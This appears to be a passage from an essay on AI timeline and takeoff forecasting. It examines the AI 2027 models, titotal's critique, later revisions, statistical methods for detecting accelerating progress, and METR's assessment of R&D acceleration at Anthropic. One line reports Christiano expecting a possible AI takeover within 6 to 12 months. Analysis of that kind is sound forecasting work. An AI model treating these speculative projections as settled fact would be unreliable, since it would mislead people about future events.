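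These figures may hide some of AI's effect, because the IMF says that the AI boom is offsetting damage from higher oil and gas prices. But much of that boom is spending on chips and equipment, which raises output whether or not AI does much useful work. The OECD estimates that wider use of AI could add 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points to annual productivity growth. Xinhua reports that less than 10 percent of people use AI intensively at work every day, and that most firms that have adopted it have not yet reorganised around it. Firms also needed years of costly reorganisation before steam engines and computers raised productivity much.

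Ordinary growth is weaker evidence against a slow takeoff in the 2030s. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* describes a simple economy in which AI can replace people completely, so world output is human output plus AI output. If AI output triples every year, the first one-year doubling of world output comes in the year AI goes from producing as much as people to producing three times as much. In the table, human output also grows 3 percent a year, and that doubling comes in 2032.

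| Year | AI output at year's end, compared with human output | Growth in world output |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 0.5% | 3.3% |
| 2027 | 1.4% | 3.9% |
| 2028 | 4% | 5.7% |
| 2029 | 12% | 11% |
| 2030 | 34% | 24% |
| 2031 | 100% | 53% |
| 2032 | 291% | 102% |

World output more than doubles from 2028 to 2031, so this takeoff is slow by Christiano's definition, yet growth in 2026 looks normal. The result depends on how quickly AI output grows. If it grew tenfold a year instead, the takeoff would be fast, because world output would have risen by only about a quarter in the four years before its first one-year doubling, which would begin when AI produced about an eighth as much as people. If AI output only doubled each year, as in Erdil's extrapolation of revenue, world output would never double in a single year.

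The growth figures therefore make a slow takeoff around 2030 very unlikely, but they don't show whether Kokotajlo's response or Christiano's is right. Progress in AI helps us choose between the two. In early 2026 AI was ahead of Cotra's forecast, and AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028.

Suppose a forecaster starts with the probabilities in the first column of figures below. The forecaster treats ordinary growth as ruling out a short timeline with a slow takeoff, and thinks recent AI progress was three times more likely if timelines are short than if they are long. The numbers are illustrative.

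| Combination | At the start | After ordinary growth | After rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short timeline, slow takeoff | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Short timeline, fast takeoff | 10% | 11% | 27% |
| Long timeline, slow takeoff | 60% | 67% | 55% |
| Long timeline, fast takeoff | 20% | 22% | 18% |

Ordinary growth by itself lowers the chance of a short timeline from 20 to 11 percent and raises the chance of a fast takeoff only from 30 to 33 percent. Rapid AI progress then raises the chance of a short timeline to 27 percent and of a fast takeoff to 45 percent. The evidence to late 2026 therefore favours Kokotajlo's response over Christiano's, though someone who shares Erdil's doubts about what AI's test results mean for real work would make the adjustment for AI progress much smaller. The evidence favours a takeoff that is fast *by Christiano's definition*, in which the economy reacts late,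 but AI's abilities could still rise smoothly throughout.

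## Forecasts that extrapolate to a threshold and expect an explosion after it

AI 2027 extrapolates a trend to a threshold and then predicts superintelligence within a year of crossing it. Its forecasters used one model to estimate when the threshold would be crossed and another to estimate how quickly superintelligence would follow, so the two predictions are based on different evidence. Earlier forecasters combined trend extrapolation with an explosion in other ways, and the AI Futures Project has since rebuilt its own models several times.

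### Extending effective compute

In Tom Davidson's 2023 model, the trend turns into an explosion gradually. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) explains that Davidson split research on software and chips into many tasks, then estimated how much effective compute AI would need to do 20 percent of them and how much to do them all. Between those levels, AI contributes more and more to research, which raises effective compute, so the trend steepens a little with each task AI takes over.

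With Davidson's settings, the model gave human-level AI in 2040. Compute and algorithms have since improved faster than he expected, and with newer figures the same model gives the late 2020s or early 2030s. The date therefore depends heavily on the data and on how much effective compute is assumed to be enough for human-level AI. Like Cotra in a 2020 report, Davidson took that amount from estimates of the computing needed to train something like a human brain. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, every factor of ten in that estimate moves the date by about a year.

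In his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner switched more sharply from extrapolating a trend to expecting an explosion. He estimated that larger training runs and better algorithms were each adding about half an order of magnitude (roughly a threefold increase) to effective compute every year. He compared GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a bright high-school student, and argued that another advance of that size by 2027 could produce AI able to do an AI researcher's job. Expecting this, he wrote, required only "believing in straight lines on a graph." He then predicted progress faster than the trend, because automated researchers might fit a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less, which at his rate is a 100,000-fold gain. The trend lines support a forecast of how much effective compute there will be in 2027, but the claim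 that this amount is enough to automate research depends on the comparison with schoolchildren.

### The two models behind AI 2027

The AI Futures Project published AI 2027 in April 2025. It is a month-by-month story, partly written by Scott Alexander, in which a leading company automates coding early in 2027 and has superintelligence by the end of the year. This timeline was not anyone's median forecast. Kokotajlo's median for the coding milestone was 2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland's was 2030.

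The two models meet at that milestone, the *superhuman coder*. This is an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, but much faster and more cheaply. More exactly, it would match a company whose programmers were all as good as its best one, worked 30 times as fast and had 30 copies each.

Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic used two methods to forecast when a superhuman coder would arrive. The simpler one extended METR's time horizons at 80 percent success, starting from 15 minutes in early 2025 with a doubling time of 4.5 months. Jurkovic guessed that a superhuman coder would need a horizon of a month and a half of work, and Lifland guessed ten years. They gave roughly equal weight to an exponential and to a curve on which each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before. The table shows how many years from early 2025 it would take to reach each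 threshold, with METR's long-run doubling time of seven months for comparison.

| Horizon required | Doublings from 15 minutes | Constant 7 months | Constant 4.5 months | 4.5 months, then 10% less each time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months (Jurkovic) | 10.0 | 5.8 years | 3.7 years | 2.4 years |
| 10 years (Lifland) | 16.3 | 9.5 years | 6.1 years | 3.1 years |
| No limit | – | never | never | 3.8 years |

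Lifland's threshold is about 80 times as high as Jurkovic's. That difference delays the forecast date by 2.4 years on the exponential with 4.5-month doublings, but by less than eight months on the curve with shrinking doubling times. The date depends most on the choice of curve. The forecasters also added a few months for the AI to become cheap, and subtracted time because AI would help researchers along the way.

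The takeoff model started from the superhuman coder and didn't extend METR's trend. The forecasters listed milestones from there to superintelligence and estimated, for each gap, how long human researchers would need to cross it unaided and how much AI would speed them up. If people would need four years and AI made research eight times as fast, for example, the step would take six months. Faster research doesn't speed up overall progress by the same factor, because progress also comes from more chips. According to passages from Astral Codex Ten collected under the title *ai 2027*, better algorithms account for about half of AI's progress since 2020, so making algorithmic progress ten times as fast on a fixed stock of chips would make overall progress about five times as fast.

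With the forecasters' median settings, each doubling of the research speed-up took roughly 0.7 times as long as the one before. This is the growth law with accelerating returns. At that ratio, an unlimited number of doublings would take only about 3.3 times as long as the first. The forecasters used their own estimate of the first gap, between a superhuman coder and a superhuman researcher, to work out how quickly research gets harder. The explosion in AI 2027 is therefore based on judgements about research, not on a measured trend.

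### A curve that bends by assumption

In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (June 2025), the pseudonymous physicist titotal criticized the model that set the date, mainly for its curve of shrinking doubling times. All the doublings fit into 45 months, so the curve reaches infinity at that point regardless of where it starts or what threshold the forecaster chooses. Even if AI began with a horizon of a nanosecond and needed one of a trillion years, the curve would predict a superhuman coder before the end of 2029.

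A Reddit user tried something similar with the forecasters' code, cutting the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. That adds about 36 doublings, or 13 years at a constant 4.5 months each. The median date moved to 2035, but the most likely date was still in mid-2026. Since a 60-billion-fold cut in the starting horizon barely changed the forecast, the forecast depends little on the measurement of that horizon. The 10 percent reduction mattered far more, and the original model treated it as certain.

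The "exponential" curve also bent upward, because the code applied the speed-up from AI-assisted research to both curves. The curve with shrinking doubling times therefore accelerated twice. titotal ran the speed-up formula backwards and found it implied that AI progress in early 2025 was already about two thirds faster than in 2022. Jurkovic's own estimate was that AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by 3 to 30 percent.

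METR's measurements weren't enough to determine which curve was right. titotal fitted two accelerating curves, each with three parameters, to the same 11 data points, and both fit about equally well. By 2030, one curve reached an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months.

The forecasters preferred their other method, which started from the date when AI would reach top scores on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning engineering tasks. In their write-up, they fitted a curve to past scores and estimated a date between early 2026 and early 2027. But the simulation used date ranges that each forecaster entered by hand, not the curve. Lifland's ran from September 2025 to January 2031. He told titotal that the curve had informed these ranges.

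Some readers had also judged the forecast by a graph that neither model produced. The graph showed each doubling taking 15 percent less time than the one before, instead of 10 percent. Its first version left out GPT-2 and GPT-3, whose very short horizons made the fit look worse. Lifland agreed that the graph didn't represent the model, though colleagues had cited new results as consistent with the graph.

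These criticisms show that much of the acceleration the model predicted was built into its assumptions, but not that doubling times will stay constant. Titotal accepts that a curve of this kind can be a fair approximation for a short period.

### What the forecasters conceded

The AI Futures Project accepted several errors in its *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* and paid titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, $500 each. The corrections moved the time-horizon model's median date for a superhuman coder, with Lifland's settings, from August 2027 to November 2029, and cut the chance of one by the end of 2027 from about 55 to about 30 percent. A bug titotal found in the speed-up formula accounted for nine months of the change. The forecasters replied that errors of this size are normal in a young field and that the alternative to a flawed model is intuition alone.

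They defended the curve with shrinking doubling times and said they should have given it *more* weight. An AI that outperforms people at tasks of every length has an infinite time horizon by definition, because METR measures tasks by how long people take. An exponential curve never reaches infinity, so the doubling times must shrink at some point if such an AI is possible. They also argued that long tasks have more skills in common than short ones. An AI that can manage a thousand-year project has probably learned most of what a two-thousand-year project requires, whereas moving from one-minute tasks to two-minute tasks may require new skills.

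The argument from infinity is sound on that definition, but it gives neither a starting date nor a rate. It would hold even if horizons doubled steadily until 2040 and only then began to grow faster. In a note to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), a version of the December announcement with readers' comments, Kokotajlo allows that horizons might reach infinity through a "discontinuous phase shift" instead of a smooth bend. A forecaster unsure when the shift would come should still let its probability rise gradually over time. On that reading, a smooth curve in the forecast can represent uncertainty about the date of a jump rather than a prediction of gradual progress.

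### Whether AI 2027 was ever a simple extrapolation

Readers also complained that METR's trend line implied a later date than AI 2027 did. Kwa and colleagues had projected that AI would complete month-long software tasks with 50 percent reliability in mid-2029. AI 2027 places a superhuman coder about two years earlier, and such a coder would need to be much more reliable.

The forecasters answered that they had never simply extended METR's line. They had adjusted it for the faster doubling of 2024 and 2025, for the possibility that later doublings might get easier, and for AI's help with research. These adjustments explain the gap, but each one makes the forecast date earlier. With Jurkovic's threshold, shortening the doubling time from METR's seven months to 4.5 makes the date 2.1 years earlier, and letting the doubling time keep shrinking makes it another 1.3 years earlier.

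The scenario was also nearly finished before METR published its measurements. Kokotajlo's median for human-level AI was 2027 when the group began writing. It had since moved to 2028, mostly for reasons unrelated to METR's graph, though he recalled feeling slightly relieved by it. So the date in the story didn't originally come from the time-horizon trend, and premise 1 fits AI 2027 less well than its published model suggests. But this defence is awkward, because if the forecasters had the date before the model, the agreement between the model and the scenario is weaker evidence for both.

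By the end of 2025, Kokotajlo was relying on extrapolation. The group's new model conflicted with his sense that automated coding couldn't be more than five years away. He decided his intuition was probably wrong and moved his forecast later.

### One set of equations before and after the threshold

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced its two models with one and changed the main milestone to an *automated coder*, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using it for coding. This milestone is easier to reach than the superhuman coder, which also had to be very efficient.

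The new model uses time horizons only to estimate how much effective compute an automated coder requires. It converts METR's trend over time into a trend over effective compute and extends it to whatever horizon the forecaster considers sufficient. It then fits a curve for the share of coding tasks that AI can do, which reaches 100 percent at that amount of effective compute. Faster coding lets a company run experiments sooner. The model also tracks *research taste*, the skill of choosing directions and experiments and learning from the results. A commenter on *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* summarised how these produce software progress, which in simplified form is

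dS/dt = T · X · S^(1−β)

Here S is software efficiency, T is research taste, X is the rate of experiments, and β again measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Suppose taste doubles *m* times for each doubling of effective compute. If chips and the rate of experiments stay fixed, the equation becomes the growth law with an exponent of 1 + m − β, so progress accelerates if *m* is larger than β.

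The same equations apply before and after the milestone, so AI's help with research already speeds up progress slightly before it. The result was much less explosive than in AI 2027. With Lifland's median settings, each doubling of the research speed-up would take 20 percent longer than the last if only taste improved. Successive doublings got shorter in 38 percent of simulations, and in 17 percent they shortened at least as quickly as in AI 2027.

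The forecast date for the superhuman coder also moved later, from January 2027 to December 2031 in a like-for-like comparison with median settings. The AI Futures Project traced the difference of about five years to four sources.

| What changed in the model | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| AI helps research less before it can do all the coding | 2 years |
| Compute and the research workforce grow more slowly | 1 year |
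| Experiments need computing power as well as labour | 1 year |
| New parameter values, mostly for time horizons | 1 year |

New measurements of time horizons account for about 0.6 of those years. The rest comes from rethinking how research works and revising estimates of its inputs.

The curve's shape still affected the forecast more than anything METR had measured. Kokotajlo's settings gave an automated coder in 2029 with shrinking doubling times and in 2034 with constant ones. With the recent doubling time of about four months, even the constant version gave 2030. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticised this sensitivity, finding that the parameter for how much easier each doubling gets could alone move the date from 2028 to 2049. METR's alternative has 8 parameters instead of 33.

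The required horizon was just as uncertain. Kokotajlo set it at three years of work and Lifland at about 125 years, a difference of 5.4 doublings. A commenter thought both were far too long because coding could stop slowing research well before AI reached either. In the spring of 2026, Kokotajlo moved his forecast to an earlier date, partly because he lowered his required horizon to one year, as the AI Futures Project explained. At four months per doubling, that change alone makes the forecast about six months earlier, without any improvement in AI.

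### Do short timelines and fast takeoffs go together?

In the AI Futures Project's simulations, doubling times shortened faster than AI 2027's median in 35 percent of the runs that produced a superhuman coder in 2027, about twice the share in all runs.

One reason is that more powerful automation speeds up research both before and after the coding milestone. The other is that the forecasters built into the simulations an assumption that if AI improves quickly at coding, it probably improves quickly at research taste too. The assumption is plausible, but it means the simulations aren't independent evidence that early takeoffs are fast.

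Kokotajlo argued in 2021 that an early arrival of transformative AI makes a gradual takeoff less likely, but he doubted this conclusion. Like Altman, he thought a late arrival might come with a compute overhang. He also thought the first methods to work may use computing power so inefficiently that improving them brings huge gains at once. He said he wanted to think about it more and trusted the model less on takeoff than on timelines.

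The forecasters also expected faster takeoffs than their model did. With Lifland's settings, half of the simulations took more than five years to get from an automated coder to superintelligence. His own median was two years and Kokotajlo's was 1.5. Lifland raised the chance of a takeoff within three years from 43 to 60 percent, mainly because the model leaves out AI that designs and builds chips or automates the wider economy. He also thought companies would turn to research that needs less computing. These are reasonable grounds, but they mean the forecasters expected a fast takeoff largely because of their own adjustments to the model's results.

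### Extending the speed-up of coding

By August 2026 the group wanted to rely less on time horizons. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged that nobody knows which horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They preferred to extrapolate *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at leading companies. They extrapolated uplift minus 1, because an uplift of 1 means no speedup.

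Kokotajlo estimated that uplift stood at 2, that uplift minus 1 doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the automated coder in the spring of 2028.

| Change to Kokotajlo's estimates | Months to an automated coder |
|---|---|
| None | 21 |
| Required uplift is 32, the full model's median | 25 |
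| Uplift minus 1 doubles every 3.5 months | 15 |
| Uplift is already 4, as Anthropic's staff reported | 13 |
| Uplift is only 1.04, the low end of a METR study | 44 |

The threshold now matters much less than it did with time horizons. Raising the required uplift from 20 to 32 delays the forecast by four months, while the range of estimates for present uplift shifts it by up to two and a half years. This is an improvement, because experiments can narrow down how much AI helps programmers now, but nobody can test what horizon a future automated coder will have. Still, the evidence is poor at both ends of that range. Anthropic's figure comes from employees' impressions, and METR thought its own figure was too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part in its study.

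The group also extrapolated the revenue of the leading AI company, which had grown tenfold for every 15 points on Epoch AI's capabilities index. Kokotajlo was struck that uplift, revenue and time horizons gave him nearly the same date. But he had chosen the settings for all three. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* says the forecasters may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views, although they tried not to look at the results first.

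Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the AI 2027 scenario's pace, and later raised this to 75 percent. At 65 percent, the scenario's takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 75 percent, according to the August update, an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027. The grading tests the early part of the scenario, which is mostly near-term trends, but it can't test whether the later part gets the distance to superintelligence right, because AI progress hasn't reached that part yet.

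The same update lengthened the projected takeoff. In earlier versions, each software improvement took effect immediately, but in the new one companies had to train a model before they could benefit. This made very fast takeoffs less likely, as one would expect from Ord's argument about generation times.

### The revision of November 2026

Less than three months later, METR's report on Anthropic indicated faster progress than these forecasts had predicted. Lifland and colleagues calculated from it that overall AI progress was 1.7 times its historical rate. Even Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive in the group, had given less than a 4 percent chance of reaching that rate by November.

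The forecasters now focused on a *superhuman AI researcher*, meaning AI good enough that a company would choose AI researchers alone over the world's best human team without AI. In August, Kokotajlo had given a 50 percent chance that this would arrive before 2029. In November, all the forecasters thought it likely in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slowed development. They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. They tried several methods.

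| Method | Includes further speed-up from automation? | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line in AI's research taste | No | July or September 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research that AI can do | No | Late 2027 |
| Staff estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | No | Mid-2028 |
| A simple model by Davidson, if software alone can drive an explosion | Yes | Some time in 2027 |
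| Simulations that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | Yes | February 2027 |

Even the methods without further feedback give dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028, so the near date no longer depends on assuming that the trend bends before the threshold, as it did in AI 2027. Feedback brings the date forward by at most five to seven months. This is the difference between the simulations and the straight-line extrapolation of research taste, and part of it arises because the simulations start from a higher level of taste. However, the trends are short, and most of the data come from one company and its employees.

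The simulated date deserves less confidence than its precision suggests. To get it, the forecasters kept only the runs that matched METR's estimate, which had been very unlikely under the model. If that mismatch means the model is wrong, the few runs they kept may also be wrong about the following year. The predicted dates moved later when the runs also had to match a speed-up of 1.2 in May. Lifland and colleagues looked for the error behind the mismatch but reached no firm conclusion.

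Others moved in the same direction, though not always as far. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) also reported that Christiano, the best-known advocate of a gradual takeoff, now expected very rapid progress soon, with a possible AI takeover within 6 to 12 months. The dates that worried Christiano had become almost the same as those in *AI 2027*.

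The step after the superhuman researcher has much less evidence behind it. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that the group's model treats AI that can match top experts at everything as another milestone of AI research. People with long timelines usually dispute that assumption, because they expect AI to need data from fields where data are slow to collect. METR measured progress in automating AI research, so its report doesn't show which side is right. Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings, but later came to suspect that more computing power for experiments explained part of Anthropic's acceleration. If so, less of the acceleration came from the feedback that would drive an explosion.

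The same assumption affects the group's advice on slowing down. In November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated that such a rule would delay a superhuman AI researcher by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. The second delay is longer because, in the forecasting model, AI research still sets the pace after the superhuman researcher arrives, so each further round of improvement has to wait. If Tadepalli's sceptics are right and data from the outside world set the pace instead, companies could collect those data during the waiting period, and the rule would delay white-collar automation by less.

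## Telling a break from a trend while it happens

When METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out in November, Anthropic's progress had already been unusually fast for about a year, by METR's estimate. Forecasters who expect a trend to break would like to notice sooner, and they also need to know what kind of change it is. If the trend has only become steeper, they can keep extrapolating with a new doubling time. If the doubling time keeps shrinking, any measurement of it will soon be out of date. After a single jump, the old doubling time may still be right, but they have to change the forecast date.

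### Four paths from the same starting point

Suppose AI time horizons have been doubling every six months. The table shows how many more times they would double on four paths. On the runaway path, the next doubling takes six months and each later one takes 20 percent less time than the one before. On the last path, one new model adds two doublings at once, and then the old pace resumes.

| Path | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months | 18 months | 24 months |
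|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady trend | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Steeper trend (doubling every 3 months) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| Runaway growth | 0.5 | 1 | 2.3 | 4.1 | 7.2 |
| Jump of two doublings | 2.5 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |

After a year, the steeper trend and the jump have reached the same level, so a forecaster can only tell them apart by looking at the models released during that year. Runaway growth is the hardest to spot early, because the time horizon is only about 20 percent longer than on the steady trend after one year, though it is nine times as long after two. Two stretches of data can show that a slope has changed, but a forecaster needs at least three to see that it keeps changing.

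Measurement error makes it harder to tell a break from a trend. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6, from 5.3 to 66 hours, is 3.6 doublings wide. A single measurement that imprecise at month 12 might not rule out any of the four paths.

### How many improvements an observer needs to see

Li and colleagues calculated how soon an ideal observer could recognise runaway growth. In their model, software improves in separate steps, each multiplying its level by the same factor. The wait for the next step is random but gets shorter on average as the software improves, because better software does more of the research. With their illustrative values, each doubling of the software's level makes further improvements arrive about 31 percent faster.

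Randomness affects when the software reaches infinity but not whether it does, which still depends on whether r is above 1. The date is the sum of the waits between steps, and the average wait shrinks by a constant factor with each step. If each step is a doubling, the waits average 4.5 months, 3.4 months, 2.6 months and so on, for a total of 19 months. The first few waits make up most of that total, so the date varies widely, with a 90 percent chance of falling between 9.7 and 31.9 months. If progress comes in steps of 1 percent, good and bad luck largely cancel out, and the 90 percent range is only 15.5 to 17.9 months.

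To detect the acceleration, the observer records the waits for the first *n* improvements and then decides whether the improvements have been arriving at a constant rate or speeding up. For a 5 percent chance of error either way, the observer needs about

n ≈ 3.2 / ℓ^(2/3)

improvements, where ℓ is the rise in the logarithm of the arrival rate that each improvement brings. If improvements are an eighth of the size, the observer needs only four times as many, and can therefore decide after about half as much total acceleration. The formula is most accurate for small steps. The table uses exact values.

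| Size of each improvement | Improvements needed | Average time until the decision | Software gain by then | Average time left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 6.6 months | 3.6-fold | 10.1 months |
| 10% | 30 | 11.4 months | 17-fold | 5.6 months |
| A doubling | 9 | 17.3 months | 512-fold | 1.7 months |

Runaway growth in small steps gives plenty of warning. If progress comes in doublings, however, the observer can't be confident until the software is 512 times as good, when less than two months remain on average. Waiting for confidence may then be a poor policy. To have a 95 percent chance of being ready, a response that takes a year to prepare has to begin while the average doubling still takes at least 5.6 months. In the illustration, the average doubling takes 4.5 months at the start, so it is already too late to begin.

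Real observers would do worse than the ideal one, who knows the original rate of improvement and the strength of any acceleration, and sees every improvement as it arrives. Li and colleagues think that not knowing the original rate would raise the number of improvements needed to detect an acceleration by about 60 percent, though they haven't proved it. An observer who checked again after every improvement would also raise more false alarms.

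People also don't agree on what counts as one improvement. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts, which it grouped into 372 families of related results. An observer counting ideas could have started from either number.

### The combined capability score

Ho and colleagues ran a more practical test using the score that places models and benchmarks on one scale. They simulated AI models whose capability suddenly began to rise twice as fast, generated benchmark results for them, and fitted two straight lines joined at a break. With realistic noise, this method detected the change within two to three months if the acceleration affected every model, and took longer if it affected only a quarter of them. Eight times as much noise made detection take about four times as long. The researchers were surprised that a fourfold acceleration was hardly quicker to detect than a twofold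 one.

The method also found an acceleration in 38 percent of the simulations that didn't contain one. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a one in five chance that progress has sped up, and that the method never misses a real speed-up. After an alarm, the chance is

0.20 / (0.20 + 0.80 × 0.38) ≈ 40 percent

An alarm is therefore a reason to look for other evidence, which is how Ho and colleagues suggest using it.

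On real benchmark results, the method detected the speed-up of April 2024. The best models' capability rose by 0.352 units a year before it and 0.689 afterwards. That is 1.95 times as fast, just below the researchers' threshold of a twofold change. Their overall rate of 0.55 units a year doesn't show this change. If progress continued at the later rate for three years, a forecaster using 0.55 would have predicted the resulting level of capability about nine months too late.

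Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined the same change in more detail. It fitted eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola, to early data and checked how well each predicted the following six months. On three of four measures, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models made a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast. This fits a small discontinuity followed by a steeper trend, but several curves that keep accelerating also predicted well, so the data can't rule out the early part of a runaway acceleration.

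The three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and train AI on the results. The fourth measure is a programming test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools. It showed no acceleration, but it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. AI progress may have sped up mainly on tasks that suit the new training methods.

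A single score is too uncertain to show whether progress has broken from the trend. On its index, Epoch AI gave Alibaba's Qwen3-Max a score of 145, with an interval from 139.5 to 152.5. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5, released about 14 months later, scores 150. At that pace, the interval for Qwen3-Max covers about nine months of progress, and the much narrower interval for OpenAI's o4-mini still covers three. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the organisation also changed the index's statistical method in November 2026, so a difference between scores from before and after that date could come from the new calculation rather than a change in AI.

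### Time horizons at the edge of the test

The estimated recent slope of METR's time-horizon trend is sensitive to the choice of tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) re-estimated the trend with a revised set of tasks. The doubling time since 2019 hardly changed, at about 196 days, but the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days, which made recent progress look about a quarter faster. The new figure was within the old margin of error, so the two estimates don't conflict.

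METR's time-horizon series fits a steeper trend since 2023 or 2024, but it can't show much about what has happened since early 2026, because the tasks have become too easy for the newest models. In May, when METR published a figure for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it added a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. It had no figures then for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7. Claude Opus 4.6 already had a time horizon of about 12 hours in February, and the trend would pass 16 hours less than two months later, with a doubling time of 131 days.

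It is also hard to say whether Opus 4.6 was itself a jump. Cotra had guessed a time horizon of 24 hours for the end of 2026. With a doubling every 131 days, that implies about 4.2 hours in early February. METR's central estimate for Opus 4.6, about 12 hours, is roughly six and a half months ahead of that trend, but the interval runs from six weeks to 17 months ahead. Cotra didn't take the 12 hours literally, partly because METR had fewer very long tasks and had often estimated how long people would need for them instead of timing anyone.

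The newer evidence that Kinniment and colleagues published in November came from public models, so it couldn't reveal a jump in a model that a company had not yet released.

A narrower series may contain a real break, but there too the tests were inadequate for measuring it. In *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, researchers measured what OpenAI's model could do without writing out its reasoning. They had earlier predicted a time horizon of 30 minutes for this kind of task by the end of the decade. Astra did so much better than earlier models on problems with many steps that one commenter worried about horizons of a couple of hours within a year. But it scored at least 98 percent on 10 of the 37 benchmarks, compared with four for GPT-5.5, and the usual curve no longer fitted well. The researchers had to add ten invented benchmarks with longer tasks to get even a rough estimate.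 A large jump is the change most likely to put a model beyond the range a test can measure, which leaves the size of the jump unknown.

### Faster progress inside Anthropic

METR's assessment avoided one of these problems because its staff could see results for unreleased models. They spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and held about fifteen interviews. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the main statistical evidence was Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's index. Scores on that index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

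Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR thought Anthropic's earlier figures might have been too low, or its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. If the earlier figures were too low, some of the apparent acceleration comes from that error.

The estimate also depends on where the new line begins. Anthropic fits two straight lines and divides the slope of the second by the slope of the first. After Mythos, this gave an acceleration of 1.86 if the second line began with Claude Opus 4.5, and 4.28 if it began with Opus 4.6, one model later. A second line this short can't distinguish a steeper trend from a single jump. Claude Opus 4.7, which came out after Mythos, was back on the old line, but it was less capable than Mythos, so it didn't show that the frontier had slowed.

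According to Globaia, METR's figure was higher than Anthropic's published figure mainly because METR included newer, unreleased models. Access to unreleased models can reveal an acceleration months earlier. Without it, changes in the delay before release can distort the trend. Suppose a company's best models improve steadily by 15 points a year, and the company cuts the delay from six months to three over one year. Outsiders then see 15 points of progress in nine months, which looks a third faster than it was. If the company instead lengthens the delay from three months to six, they see 15 points in fifteen months, and steady progress looks like a slowdown.

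*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. METR also saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent a further speed-up over the next year. This makes continued acceleration plausible, but evidence of runaway growth would have to show the slope rising repeatedly. The AI Futures Project's estimates of a 1.2-fold speed-up in May and a 1.7-fold one by November come closest, but they are two rough figures, mostly from one company.

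Outsiders also have to take much of this on trust, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the evidence could help other developers move faster. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine them.

Even people with access to unpublished evidence disagreed about where Anthropic stood. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compared Anthropic's August risk report with what METR had revealed about the private version. The public report said that AI was speeding up research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate of just under 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's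 leading indicators. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold by 15 July, almost four months earlier.

### How much of the research AI does

Measures of AI's contribution to research come closer to tracking the feedback that could drive a runaway. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 percent of the company's research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February.

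Two data points can't determine the shape of a curve. If the February figure is exactly 1 percent, a straight line gives 51 percent for February 2027, while an S-shaped curve that levels off at 100 percent gives 92 percent. An exponential passes 100 percent, which is impossible, before December 2026. Anthropic also relied on ratings by its own models, so a change in their rating standards would look like a change in Claude's role.

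Claude's share of the work doesn't determine how much it speeds up progress. If Claude did its 26 percent instantly and helped with nothing else, a project would take 74 percent as long as before, and progress would be 1.35 times as fast. METR estimated that the speed of progress had doubled and thought most of the increase was due to AI. For both the 26 percent figure and METR's estimate to be right, Claude must also be speeding up work that people lead, or doing useful work that nobody would otherwise have done.
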